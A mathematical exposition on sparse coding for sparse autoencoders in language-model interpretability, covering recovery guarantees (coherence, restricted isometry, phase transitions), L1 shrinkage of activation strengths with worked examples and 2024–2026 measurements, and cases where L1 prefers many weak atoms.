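*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that a null vector is unlikely to have half its weight on just $k$ entries when $k$ is much smaller than $n$. To get a guarantee, mathematicians have either looked for simpler properties of $D$ that imply the null space property or assumed that $D$ is random.

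### Guarantees from coherence and restricted isometry

The coherence $\mu$ of a dictionary, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, is the simplest of these properties to compute. Let $h$ be a null vector. Taking the inner product of $Dh = 0$ with atom $i$ gives

$$h_i = -\sum_{j\ne i} h_j \langle d_i, d_j\rangle, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |h_i| \le \mu\,\big(\lVert h\rVert_1 - |h_i|\big).$$

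Rearranged, this says that no single entry exceeds $\frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\lVert h\rVert_1$. Any $k$ entries therefore add up to at most $\frac{k\mu}{1+\mu}\lVert h\rVert_1$, which is less than half of $\lVert h\rVert_1$ whenever

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big).$$

Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that, below this bound, the sparsest code is unique and L1 finds it. Kutyniok's survey gives the same bound for orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that refits all the strengths after adding each atom. Low coherence is therefore not a reason to prefer L1 to a greedy search.

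The bound cannot cover many active atoms, because an overcomplete dictionary cannot have very low coherence. The Welch bound gives the minimum:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}.$$

*The Sparsity Gap* (2010) notes that when there are at least twice as many atoms as dimensions, the coherence cannot fall much below $1/\sqrt d$. The theorem therefore applies only up to roughly $\sqrt d/2$ active atoms, or somewhat more when $n$ is only a few times $d$.

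Coherence considers atoms two at a time. The restricted isometry property, which Candès and Tao introduced, considers larger sets. The constant $\delta_s$ is the smallest number for which

$$(1-\delta_s)\lVert a\rVert_2^2 \le \lVert Da\rVert_2^2 \le (1+\delta_s)\lVert a\rVert_2^2$$

holds for every code $a$ with at most $s$ active atoms. If $\delta_s$ is small, any $s$ atoms behave almost as if they were perpendicular. The relevant size for codes with $k$ active atoms is $s = 2k$, because the difference of two such codes can have $2k$ non-zero entries. If $\delta_{2k} < 1$, this difference cannot vanish under $D$, so the sparsest code is unique.

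L1 recovery requires a smaller constant. Candès proved in 2008 that $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$ is enough. Other researchers raised the limit several times, and Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, brought it to $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$. This is one case of their condition

$$\delta_{tk} < \sqrt{\frac{t-1}{t}} \qquad \text{for some } t \ge \tfrac43,$$

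with $t = 2$. Larger values of $t$ allow a larger constant but apply it to larger sets of atoms. Cai and Zhang also show that the limit is sharp. For any higher limit and a large enough $k$, some dictionary satisfies the weaker condition and L1 still fails on one of its sparse codes. Many other dictionaries above the limit may work perfectly well.

According to Kutyniok, the explicit constructions known at the time needed a number of dimensions that grew almost as fast as $k^2$. This is little better than the coherence bound, and random dictionaries need far fewer dimensions.

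### Random dictionaries and the phase transition

Draw every entry of $D$ independently from a normal distribution. *Derandomizing compressed sensing with combinatorial design* (2018) gives a short proof that $D$ then has the null space property of order $k$, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $d$, provided that

$$d \ge C\,k \ln\!\Big(\frac{en}{k}\Big)$$

for some constant $C$. The null space of such a dictionary is a random subspace with $n-d$ dimensions. The vectors that would break the null space property make up a small part of the unit sphere, and a theorem by Gordon shows that a random subspace probably misses that part altogether if $d$ is larger than a measure of its size. That measure grows in proportion to $k\ln(en/k)$, so the number of active atoms can be nearly proportional to $d$, compared with $\sqrt d$ for the coherence bound. But the theorem leaves $C$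 unspecified, which makes it hard to apply to a dictionary of a particular size.

Donoho and Tanner obtained more precise answers from geometry. $D$ maps the $n$-dimensional L1 ball to a polytope in $d$ dimensions. The codes with L1 norm 1, a given support of $k$ atoms and given signs form a face of the ball with $k$ corners. If the image of this face is also a face of the polytope, basis pursuit recovers all those codes. If the image instead passes through the polytope's interior, a code with a smaller L1 norm can produce the same $x$. *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* counts the faces of the ball whose images are still faces. Their fraction is the fraction of supports and sign patterns for which basis pursuit recovers the code.

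For large random dictionaries, this fraction jumps from nearly zero to nearly one, for codes with $k$ active atoms, as the number of dimensions $d$ passes a value called the weak threshold. Recovering every such code requires $d to pass a higher value, the strong threshold. *Living on the edge* (2013) recounts that Donoho's early analysis gave a bound that experiments suggested was sharp, but did not prove that a transition existed. Later work proved that it does, and *Phase Transition of Convex Programs for Linear Inverse Problems* (2018) locates the transition for L1 both with and without a non-negativity constraint.

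L1 fails on a particular code when the null space contains a direction in which the L1 norm does not grow. Such directions form a cone, and a random null space almost always misses it if $d$ is greater than the cone's effective dimension. For a code with $k$ active atoms, that is approximately

$$d^* = \min_{\tau\ge0}\Big\{k(1+\tau^2) + (n-k)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(|g|-\tau)_+^2\big]\Big\},$$

where $g$ is a standard normal variable and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Setting $\tau^2 = 2\ln(n/k)$ makes the second term small and the first roughly $2k\ln(n/k)$, a convenient estimate of the dimensions needed. The true minimum is lower at realistic sizes.

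*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses $k\ln(n/k)$, without the factor of 2. For a million features with 100 active at once, this gives about 920 dimensions. The formula above gives about 1,300, so L1 would probably fail at 920. The paper's broader point still holds, since both figures are well below the 4,096 dimensions it takes as a typical layer width.

The theory also covers the non-negative codes of a ReLU autoencoder. The polytope is then the image of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. *A rigorous geometry-probability equivalence in characterization of ℓ1-optimization* (2013) credits Donoho and Tanner with observing that L1 minimisation recovers every non-negative code with $k$ active atoms if and only if any $k$ corners of this image span a face. In the formula for $d^*$, $g$ replaces $|g|$, which halves the second term for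 any given $\tau$. Requiring non-negative strengths reduces the number of dimensions needed because it rules out every competing code with a negative strength.

### The numbers for a GPT-2 autoencoder

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,896 atoms on 768-dimensional activation vectors from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. On average, 35.66 atoms were active. The guarantees are far apart at these sizes, regardless of the experiment's results.

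The Welch bound gives

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{16{,}896-768}{768\times16{,}895}} \approx 0.035,$$

so the coherence theorem requires $k < (1 + 28.4)/2 = 14.7$. Even a dictionary with its atoms spread out as evenly as possible would be covered only up to 14 active atoms. A random dictionary is worse on this measure. Among its 143 million pairs of atoms, the closest would have a cosine slightly above 0.2, which reduces the guarantee to two active atoms.

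The random-dictionary estimate, by contrast, gives

$$2k\ln(n/k) = 72 \times \ln(469.3) \approx 443$$

dimensions for 36 active atoms, well within the 768 available. The more exact formula puts the transition at about 300 dimensions for codes with either sign and about 263 for non-negative ones.

| Guarantee, for $d = 768$ and $n = 16{,}896$ | Most active atoms |
|---|---|
| Sparsest code is unique, random dictionary | 384 |
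| Coherence theorem, lowest possible coherence | 14 |
| Coherence theorem, random dictionary | 2 |
| $2k\ln(n/k)$ estimate | about 70 |
| Phase transition, codes with either sign | about 115 |
| Phase transition, non-negative codes | about 140 |

For a random dictionary, one theorem thus guarantees that L1 succeeds with two active atoms, while another calculation predicts that it will nearly always succeed with 100. Both are correct, because the coherence theorem covers every code, including those whose active atoms all overlap as much as possible, with signs that make the overlaps add up. If 36 atoms are active at strength 1 and each contributes an overlap of 0.035 with an inactive atom in the same direction, the total is about 1.3, more than a genuine activation would produce. In a random dictionary, the overlaps have a typical size of 0.036 but their signs vary, so they partly cancel and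 the total is typically about $\sqrt{36}\times0.036 = 0.22$. The worst-case total grows in proportion to the number of active atoms $k$, while the typical total grows only in proportion to $\sqrt k$. The overlaps partly cancel even if all strengths are positive, because the cosines are positive for some pairs of atoms and negative for others.

Restricted isometry is also a worst-case condition, and it fails here. For codes with 36 active atoms, it depends on sets of 72 atoms. In a random dictionary of this size, a typical set of 72 can stretch the squared length of a code by a factor of about $(1+\sqrt{72/768})^2 = 1.706$, a deviation of 0.706, which is just under Cai and Zhang's limit of 0.707. But $\delta_{72}$ depends on the worst of more than $10^{200}$ such sets, and one atom together with the 71 that overlap it most gives a factor above 2. The condition therefore guarantees nothing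 for a random dictionary in which L1 would recover almost every code with 36 active atoms.

The figure of 36 is an average over inputs, so a token with 200 active features would be beyond the transition even if most tokens are well below it.

### Noise and weak activations

So far $x$ has been exactly $Da$, with every inactive feature at exactly zero. Real activation vectors are unlikely to be so clean. There may be many features at very low strength, and some of $x$ may not be a combination of atoms at all. Suppose instead that $x = Da + z$, where the noise $z$ has length at most $\varepsilon$, and let $\hat a$ be the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce $x$ to within an error $\eta \ge \varepsilon$. Cai and Zhang prove that, if $\delta_{2k} < 0.707$,

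$$\lVert \hat a - a\rVert_2 \le C_1(\varepsilon+\eta) + C_2\,\frac{r_k}{\sqrt k},$$

where $r_k$ is the sum of all the strengths in $a$ except the $k$ largest, in absolute value. The constants depend on $\delta_{2k}$ and grow without limit as it approaches 0.707. At $\delta_{2k} = 0.3$, their formula gives $C_1 \approx 2.8$ and $C_2 \approx 4.3$.

The error therefore grows gradually with the noise and with the total strength of the weak features. For example, suppose 36 features have strength 1 and another 300 have strength 0.01. The weak strengths add up to 3, so without noise the error is at most $4.3\times3/6 \approx 2.1$, while the code itself has a length of about 6. If there are no weak features and no noise, the bound is zero and recovery is exact.

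The bound is less useful at the reconstruction errors of real autoencoders. O'Neill and colleagues report a normalised squared error of 0.061, so the unexplained part of an activation vector is roughly a quarter as long as the vector. If we treat that part as noise and set $\eta = \varepsilon$, the bound at $\delta_{2k} = 0.3$ is about 1.4 times the length of $x$. The theorem would then allow an error comparable in size to the whole code, although the true error may be much smaller.

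The theorem also bounds only the distance between the two codes, so $\hat a$ can still include a few extra weak atoms or miss some that should be there. Recovering the right support with the penalised loss depends on a stricter property, the irrepresentable condition.

### Which guarantee could apply to learned atoms

Coherence is the only worst-case condition that is easy to check on a trained autoencoder, but the bound it gives is probably too low to be useful. One pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.5 lowers the bound to $k < 1.5$ for the whole dictionary, even if those atoms are almost never active. Dictionaries that have hundreds of atoms for the word "the" in different contexts, like those of Bricken and colleagues, probably contain many such pairs.

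Mendoza-Smith (2026) points out in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* that checking restricted isometry is NP-hard. He proves recovery theorems for autoencoders whose atoms have only a few non-zero entries. But he warns against reading the theorems as guarantees for the autoencoders he trained, because he chose the number of active atoms for good reconstruction and interpretability, without considering whether the theorems would apply.

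The typical-case results fit the numbers much better, but they assume random atoms, and training does not draw atoms at random. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (Donoho and Tanner, 2009) reports the phase transition in the same place for several kinds of random matrix, not only Gaussian ones. This is somewhat encouraging, but a dictionary that reflects the structure of language need not behave like a random matrix.

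A greater difficulty is that "nearly all codes" gives every support equal weight. A pair of similar atoms makes L1 fail only on codes that involve them, which are a tiny share of all supports. But if features with related meanings have similar directions and also tend to occur in the same sentences, those codes could be far more common in the data than they would be by chance.

It is possible to test one support at a time without assuming anything about randomness. Let $a$ be a non-negative code for $x$, and suppose that some vector $w$ has an inner product of exactly 1 with every active atom and less than 1 with every inactive atom. For any other non-negative code $b$ with $Db = x$,

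$$\sum_i b_i \;\ge\; \sum_i b_i\langle d_i, w\rangle = \langle x, w\rangle = \sum_i a_i.$$

Therefore, no other code can have a smaller L1 norm, and if the active atoms are linearly independent, no other code can have the same L1 norm either. One can search for $w$ with a linear program, and the result depends only on which atoms are active, not on their strengths. In the five-atom example, no such $w$ exists for the two-atom code, because the inner products of $w$ with the other three atoms would have to average more than 1.

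This test suits a learned dictionary much better than coherence does, because a bad pair of atoms elsewhere in the dictionary doesn't affect it. But it has to be run on a specific support. Running it on the true supports would show how often L1 succeeds, but nobody knows the true supports for a real network. If we run it on a code that an algorithm has returned, it can confirm only that the code minimises L1.

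All of these results also concern codes for a dictionary that is already correct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separate this from the problem of identifying the dictionary itself, and in their experiments the learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. Applying the recovery theory to a trained sparse autoencoder thus involves the following assumptions:

1. **The dictionary is correct.** Its atoms are the features that the network uses, and none are missing.
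2. **Each code is optimal.** An algorithm solves the L1 problem afresh for every input, where an autoencoder computes the code in one pass.
3. **Reconstruction is a constraint.** The code must reproduce $x$ exactly or to within a known error. An autoencoder instead trades reconstruction against the L1 penalty, which lowers the strengths.
4. **The activation vector is a sum of features.** Anything else in $x$ is small enough to treat as noise.
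5. **Few features are active on each input.** The limit on $k$ applies to every input separately, so a low average is not enough.
6. **The true code is the sparsest.** No shorter combination of atoms reproduces the same activation vector.
7. **The atoms are sufficiently spread out.** The dictionary has the null space property, or it resembles a random one closely enough for the phase transition to apply.
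8. **Supports are unrelated to the geometry of the atoms.** Typical-case results carry over only if features that occur together are no more similar in direction than other features.

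## How L1 lowers activation strengths

Basis pursuit considers only codes that reproduce $x$ exactly, so the L1 norm cannot make the reconstruction worse. With the penalised loss, making the reconstruction slightly too small lowers the total loss, up to a point, because the error term rises by less than the L1 penalty falls. The lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) is named partly for this shrinkage, which interpretability researchers also call feature suppression.

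### One atom under each penalty

Take a dictionary with a single atom $d$ of length 1, and let $x = g\,d$, so that $g$ is the true strength. A code with strength $a \ge 0$ has the loss

$$\tfrac12(g-a)^2 + \lambda a.$$

The slope of this loss is $a - g + \lambda$, which is zero at $a = g - \lambda$. If $g$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the slope is positive for every positive $a$, and the best strength is zero. The L1 solution is therefore

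$$a = \max(g - \lambda,\, 0).$$

This rule is called soft thresholding. It still holds if $x$ also has a component perpendicular to $d$, because that component adds the same amount to the loss for every $a$.

Now replace the L1 term with $\lambda$ times the count. Leaving the atom out costs $\tfrac12 g^2$. Using it costs $\lambda$ at any strength, so the best strength is $g$ itself, which removes the error completely. The atom is worth using when $\tfrac12 g^2 > \lambda$, so the solution is

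$$a = g \;\text{ if } g > \sqrt{2\lambda}, \qquad a = 0 \;\text{ otherwise},$$

which is hard thresholding. To compare the two rules, set both thresholds to 0.5, with $\lambda = 0.5$ for L1 and $\lambda = 0.125$ for the count.

| True strength | L1 | Count | Share lost under L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 10% |

Both rules keep the same two features, but L1 lowers their strengths while the count leaves them unchanged. Under L1, $\lambda$ determines both the threshold and the amount subtracted from every strength above it, so raising $\lambda$ to remove more noise also increases the bias.

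Hard thresholding also has a drawback, in that a little noise near the threshold can change the output a lot. If noise moves a strength from 0.49 to 0.51, the output jumps from 0 to 0.51 under the count penalty, but only from 0 to 0.01 under L1.

When all atoms are perpendicular, the loss splits into a separate problem for each atom. A ReLU encoder can then compute the exact L1 solution, $\max(\langle d, x\rangle - \lambda, 0)$, if each encoder row equals the matching atom, each bias is $-\lambda$ and there is no decoder offset. Even an encoder that minimised the loss perfectly would therefore shrink activations, so shrinkage is not evidence of poor training.

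Soft thresholding is also a standard step in algorithms that minimise an L1 penalty. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to the weights of a classifier that takes an autoencoder's activation strengths as inputs. After each gradient step, the training code moves every weight toward zero by the learning rate times the L1 coefficient, stopping at zero. Adding the L1 term to the loss instead would leave many weights near zero but not exactly zero. In an autoencoder's codes, the ReLU already produces exact zeros.

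### Do strong features lose more?

L1 lowers the strengths of all active features by the same amount, even though it adds more to the loss for strong features than for weak ones. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a strength of 5 adds 2.5 to the loss and a strength of 1.2 adds 0.6, whereas the count would add the same amount for both. But the solution depends on the penalty's slope, which is $\lambda$ for every active atom, so both strengths fall by 0.5, to 4.5 and 0.7. The weaker feature loses a much larger share of its strength, so the ratio between them grows from about 4.2 to 6.4.

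A squared penalty pulls harder on strong features than on weak ones. With $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}a^2$ in place of $\lambda a$, a strength of $g$ falls to $g/(1+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, every strength falls by a third, so a feature at 5 loses 1.67 and one at 1.2 loses 0.4. A penalty of $\lambda a^p$ with $p$ below 1 does the opposite, because its pull, $p\lambda a^{p-1}$, weakens as the strength grows.

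In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) lowered the penalty's exponent $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training to counter shrinkage. Their autoencoders were trained on models that predict chess and Othello moves. At $p = 0.2$, the pull on an atom at strength 5 is 28% of the pull at strength 1, and the pull at strength 0.1 is about six times the pull at strength 1. They started at $p = 1$ because early experiments that used a low exponent from the start got stuck in poor local optima.

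The constant loss of $\lambda$ also depends on squaring the reconstruction error. The standard loss that Karvonen and colleagues give as their baseline uses the length of the error itself, plus $\lambda$ times L1. Suppose the atom cannot reproduce a part of $x$ with length $r$. The loss is then $\sqrt{(g-a)^2 + r^2} + \lambda a$, and setting its slope to zero gives

$$g - a = \lambda\,\lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2.$$

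The shrinkage is now proportional to the remaining error. If the atom can reproduce $x$ perfectly and $\lambda$ is below 1, there is no shrinkage. Coefficients from papers with different error terms are therefore a poor guide to how much shrinkage to expect until they are converted.

Because L1 removes a fixed amount from each atom's strength, its effect depends on how a vector's length is divided between atoms. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) argues that sparsity suppresses variation spread over many directions, using an activation vector made of one stable component and many small random ones, all along perpendicular atoms. For example, suppose the stable component has strength 2 and 400 random components have a typical size of 0.1 each, so the random part also has a length of about 2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, L1 reduces the stable component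 to 1.5, but a random component would need to be five times its typical size to survive, so almost certainly none does. Penalizing the count instead, with the same threshold, would also remove the random components but leave the stable component at 2.

### When active atoms overlap

With overlapping atoms, the amount lost is no longer the same for each. Let $S$ be the support of an L1 solution, let $D_S$ contain its atoms, and assume that these are linearly independent. At the minimum, the error has an inner product of exactly $\lambda$ with every active atom:

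$$D_S^\top(x - D_S a_S) = \lambda \mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Without the penalty, the best strengths on this support are the least-squares strengths $a_S^{\mathrm{LS}}$, for which the right-hand side is zero. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$a_S = a_S^{\mathrm{LS}} - \lambda\, G^{-1}\mathbf{1}, \qquad G = D_S^\top D_S.$$

$G$ is the Gram matrix of the active atoms, whose entries are the cosines between them. If $x$ is exactly $Da$ and $S$ is the true support, the least-squares strengths equal the true strengths, so $\lambda G^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ accounts for all of the bias.

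For two atoms with cosine $c$, the L1 penalty lowers each strength by $\lambda/(1+c)$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, each strength falls by 0.33 if the cosine is 0.5, and by 1 if it is −0.5. The missing parts of similar atoms add up to a larger error, so the reconstruction term balances the penalty after a smaller drop in strength than it does for atoms pointing in partly opposite directions, whose missing parts partly cancel.

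Three atoms are enough for one of the strengths to rise. Let atoms 2 and 3 be perpendicular, and let atom 1 lie between them with a cosine of 0.6 to each. Solving for the bias gives

$$G^{-1}\mathbf{1} \approx (-0.71,\; 1.43,\; 1.43).$$

If all three true strengths are 2 and $\lambda = 0.5$, L1 returns 2.36 for the middle atom and 1.29 for each of the outer two. The middle atom's strength rises because it can replace some of what the outer two contribute together, at a lower total strength. The total always falls, since $\mathbf{1}^\top G^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ is positive, but an individual atom's strength can still be too high.

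### Measurements from 2024

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) credit Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey with drawing attention to shrinkage in sparse autoencoders. Earlier that year, Wright and Sharkey had trained autoencoders with 2,048 atoms on each layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activation vectors have 512 dimensions. Their loss divides the squared error by the number of dimensions $d$ and multiplies the L1 norm by a coefficient $c$. This should lower the activation of an isolated feature from $g$ to $g - cd/2$. In the convention used here, $\lambda = cd/2$, so their coefficient of 0.002 gives $\lambda = 0.512$, close to the value in the worked example.

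In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original vectors. In the sixth, they were almost the full length. Wright and Sharkey then froze the encoders, so that the same atoms would fire on the same inputs, and trained the decoders and one scaling factor per atom without an L1 penalty. Averaged over the layers, this reduced the squared error by 9%. It also made the language model's perplexity rise 24% less when the reconstruction replaced the original vector. Training only the scaling factors reduced the error by 6% and the rise in perplexity by 16%. They could not retrain the encoders without the penalty, because many more atoms then became active.

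The scaling factors also provide a test of the one-atom formula. If every feature loses the same amount, weak features should need a larger factor, but the amount added back should not depend on strength. In the fifth layer, the factor fell as an atom's average strength rose (correlation −0.71), and the amount added back was almost unrelated to strength (correlation −0.08). The formula also implies that how often a feature is active should not matter, but frequently active atoms needed larger corrections (correlation 0.57). After controlling for frequency, the correlation between strength and the amount added back rose to 0.38, so the loss was not quite constant either. Interactions between overlapping atoms might be responsible, but the experiment does not test that.

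The length of the reconstruction is an imperfect measure of shrinkage, because a reconstruction that points in a slightly wrong direction should be shorter than the original. Suppose $x$ has length 1 and the best available direction has a cosine of 0.8 with it. The closest point to $x$ along that direction has length 0.8, so an autoencoder with no penalty should return a vector 20% shorter than $x$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the vector would have length 0.6, and only the reduction from 0.8 to 0.6 would be due to L1.

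Rajamanoharan and colleagues separate the two effects by asking how much one would have to rescale the reconstructions to minimise the squared error. Their relative reconstruction bias is

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat x\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat x\cdot x]},$$

and $1/\gamma$ is the best common scaling factor. In the example, $\gamma$ is 1 without the penalty, despite the imperfect direction, and 0.75 with it. Values below 1 indicate shrinkage.

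They compared standard L1 autoencoders with their Gated design, which sets the strengths separately from deciding which atoms fire. The next table gives the range of $\gamma$ across their autoencoders for Pythia-2.8B, a larger model from the same family. It leaves out one L1 autoencoder that averaged only 0.3 active atoms and had a $\gamma$ of 0.554. The residual stream is the running total to which all of a model's layers add their outputs.

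| Where the activation vectors come from | L1 | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 0.747–0.930 | 0.985–1.007 |
| Feed-forward outputs | 0.883–0.986 | 0.993–1.012 |
| Residual stream | 0.916–1.021 | 0.991–1.008 |

Shrinkage was thus common, but its size varied a good deal across the network and grew with the penalty. For the attention outputs of one layer of Google's Gemma-7B, $\gamma$ fell from 0.895 to 0.715 as a stronger penalty reduced the average number of active atoms from 330 to 11.

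Ten of the L1 autoencoders for Gemma-7B had a $\gamma$ above 1.1, meaning that their reconstructions were too long, and one reached 2.18. In nine of these ten, fewer than a quarter of the atoms were ever active, which suggests that training had gone wrong in some other way. One Gated autoencoder for the same model had a $\gamma$ of 2.56 even though most of its atoms were in use. An autoencoder's $\gamma$ can therefore reflect more than the L1 penalty.

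Even large shrinkage can have a small effect on the squared error. If every reconstruction is $\gamma$ times its best length, the squared error increases by $(1-\gamma)^2$ times the square of that best length. For $\gamma = 0.8$, this factor is only 0.04. To test how much correcting the shrinkage would help, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained L1 autoencoder and learned a new scale and offset for each atom's strength. This removed the shrinkage but explained only a small part of the Gated autoencoders' advantage. They conclude that the Gated autoencoders had also learned better directions, so the L1 penalty probably affects more than the strengths.

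Rescaling can also exaggerate differences in strength between inputs, because a ReLU measures strength from its threshold. In a hypothetical example by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, measurements along an encoder direction average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when a feature is present, and 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when it is absent. A threshold of 1 excludes most of the false readings but reduces a typical reading of 2 to 1. Doubling the output corrects that reading and the average strength, but it turns 1.5 into 1 and 2.5 into 3, so differences between inputs are twice as large as they should be.

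### Refitting the strengths on a fixed support

Another test checks whether an autoencoder has chosen good strengths for the atoms it activated. Gao and colleagues ran a trained encoder, then held the dictionary and the set of active atoms fixed. They adjusted the active strengths to minimise the squared error, without allowing negative values. If the encoder had computed an exact L1 solution, this refinement would add back $\lambda G^{-1}\mathbf{1}$. In practice, it also corrects any other errors in the strengths. Statisticians already knew this remedy from the relaxed lasso, which selects variables with an L1 penalty and then refits their coefficients with less shrinkage.

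Gao and colleagues compared ReLU autoencoders trained with L1 against TopK autoencoders, which keep the $k$ largest strengths and have no L1 penalty. Refinement raised the strengths on average in the ReLU autoencoders but had no consistent direction in the TopK ones. Reconstruction improved in both, so improvement alone does not demonstrate shrinkage. The upward shift is much better evidence, because ordinary encoder mistakes could make strengths either too high or too low. Refinement closed only part of the gap between the two designs, which agrees with the Gated result that wrong strengths are not the only problem L1 causes.

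This test and the measurements on Pythia and Gemma date from 2024. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeats the test, but on a toy model. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features, each absent 95% of the time, into eight dimensions. The network kept 22 of the features. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 atoms on the network's activation vectors and refined two of them on 5,000 new vectors, one L1 and one TopK, with about the same number of active atoms.

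| Autoencoder | Active atoms | Reduction in squared error | Average change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

Bal reads the 91.2% as direct evidence of shrinkage. But refinement also removed nearly two thirds of the error of the TopK autoencoder, whose activation strengths showed no bias. Much of the L1 improvement could therefore have come from correcting encoder mistakes unrelated to the penalty, which makes the 22.5% rise stronger evidence of shrinkage than the 91.2%.

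Before refinement, the average squared errors at these settings were 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. If the percentages apply to these averages, refinement would reduce the errors to about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK. L1 would then have the better reconstruction, unlike in Gao and colleagues' results. Yet the L1 dictionaries matched only 77% of the 22 features on average, while the TopK dictionaries matched all of them. Correcting the strengths can therefore produce a very accurate reconstruction from a dictionary that has missed some features.

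The 22.5% figure may not apply to language models. With 22 features each present 5% of the time, an input contains 1.1 of them on average, but both autoencoders used about four atoms per input. Many of the refined strengths must therefore belong to atoms that share a feature or respond to interference, and their bias need not match that of a cleanly recovered feature.

Shrinkage still influences the choice of method. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which studies reasoning in language models, cites L1's shrinkage bias as its reason for using TopK and says TopK lets an autoencoder learn precise feature strengths. Bal's result supports only the weaker claim that the TopK strengths were correct on average. Refitting them removed 64.8% of the error, so they were not precise for each input.

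### What shrinkage changes for interpretation

Researchers often interpret an atom by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Shrinkage has little effect on this. For an atom perpendicular to the others, L1 subtracts the same amount on every text where it fires, so the order of the texts stays the same. The atom also fires on the same texts as it would under a count penalty with the same threshold, so shrinkage doesn't affect analyses that only use whether it fired.

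Shrinkage matters more when the activation strengths themselves are used. A monitor that raises an alarm when an atom's activation exceeds 1 will miss a feature with a true strength of 1.4 if $\lambda$ is 0.5. Two autoencoders trained with different penalties can give different strengths for the same feature on the same text. Ratios are unreliable even within one autoencoder, since with $\lambda = 0.5$, true strengths of 0.6 and 1.2 come out as 0.1 and 0.7.

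Bal also warns about ranking features by strength. L1 preserves the ranking when atoms are perpendicular, because they all lose the same amount, but it can change the ranking when atoms overlap. If the three atoms from the earlier example have true strengths of 2, 2.5 and 2.5, L1 returns 2.36, 1.79 and 1.79, which ranks the weakest feature first.

Shrinkage also makes reconstructions less accurate, which matters when researchers insert the autoencoder's output into the language model to see how its predictions change. Part of any change may come from the reconstructed vectors being too short rather than from the features under study. Rescaling after training can reduce this problem without changing which atoms fire. But when atoms overlap, the error left by shrinkage can activate atoms that would otherwise have stayed at zero, and rescaling cannot correct this.

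## When L1 activates many weak features instead of a few strong ones

The L1 penalty is lower for one strong activation than for many weak ones on perpendicular atoms, if both codes produce vectors of the same length. A single atom at strength 10 gives a vector of length 10 and has an L1 norm of 10. Ten perpendicular atoms of equal strength each need a strength of about 3.2 to reach that length, which brings their L1 norm to about 32. People often object that the penalty favours many weak activations, because ten atoms at strength 1 also have an L1 norm of 10, but if those atoms are perpendicular, they add up to a vector of length only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

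### When one atom points along the input

For any code that reproduces $x$ exactly with unit-length atoms, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert x\rVert_2 = \Big\lVert \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\rVert_2 \le \sum_i |a_i| = \lVert a\rVert_1.$$

The L1 norm of a code therefore cannot be less than the length of $x$. A code that uses a single atom in the direction of $x$ has exactly that norm, and any other code has a larger one unless all its atoms are parallel to $x$.

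The same holds for the penalised loss. If $x = g\,d$ and $g$ is greater than $\lambda$, soft thresholding sets the strength to $g - \lambda$ and leaves an error of $\lambda d$. The overlap of this error with any other atom is $\lambda$ times the cosine between that atom and $d$, which is less than $\lambda$, so the other atom stays at zero. The objection is therefore wrong for an input with one active feature that has its own atom. When several features are active, usually no atom points along their sum.

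### When more atoms cost less

Take a non-negative code with $Da = x$, and let $c_i$ be the cosine between atom $i$ and $x$. The inner product of both sides with $x/\lVert x\rVert_2$ gives $\sum_i a_i c_i = \lVert x\rVert_2$, so

$$\lVert a\rVert_1 = \frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\bar c},$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of these cosines, weighted by strength. The number of atoms does not appear in this formula. Minimising L1 selects the code whose atoms point most nearly along $x$ on average, whether it uses two atoms or two hundred.

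In three dimensions, let $u = (1,1,1)/\sqrt3$, and let the dictionary contain the three axis atoms and two more atoms on opposite sides of $u$, each 60 degrees from it. These two can be approximately $(0.90, -0.32, 0.29)$ and $(-0.32, 0.90, 0.29)$, which add up to $u$.

| Code for $u$ | Strength of each atom | Cosine with $u$ | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two tilted atoms | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
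| The three axis atoms | 0.58 | 0.58 | 3 | 1.73 |

No atom points along $u$, so the sparsest code has two atoms. Minimising L1 instead activates the three axis atoms, each more weakly. The test from the recovery theorems confirms that no other code has a lower L1 norm, since the vector $w = (1,1,1)$ has an inner product of 1 with each axis atom and 0.87 with each tilted atom. With the penalised loss, an input $g\,u$ also activates the three axis atoms, each at $g/\sqrt3 - \lambda$, provided this is positive.

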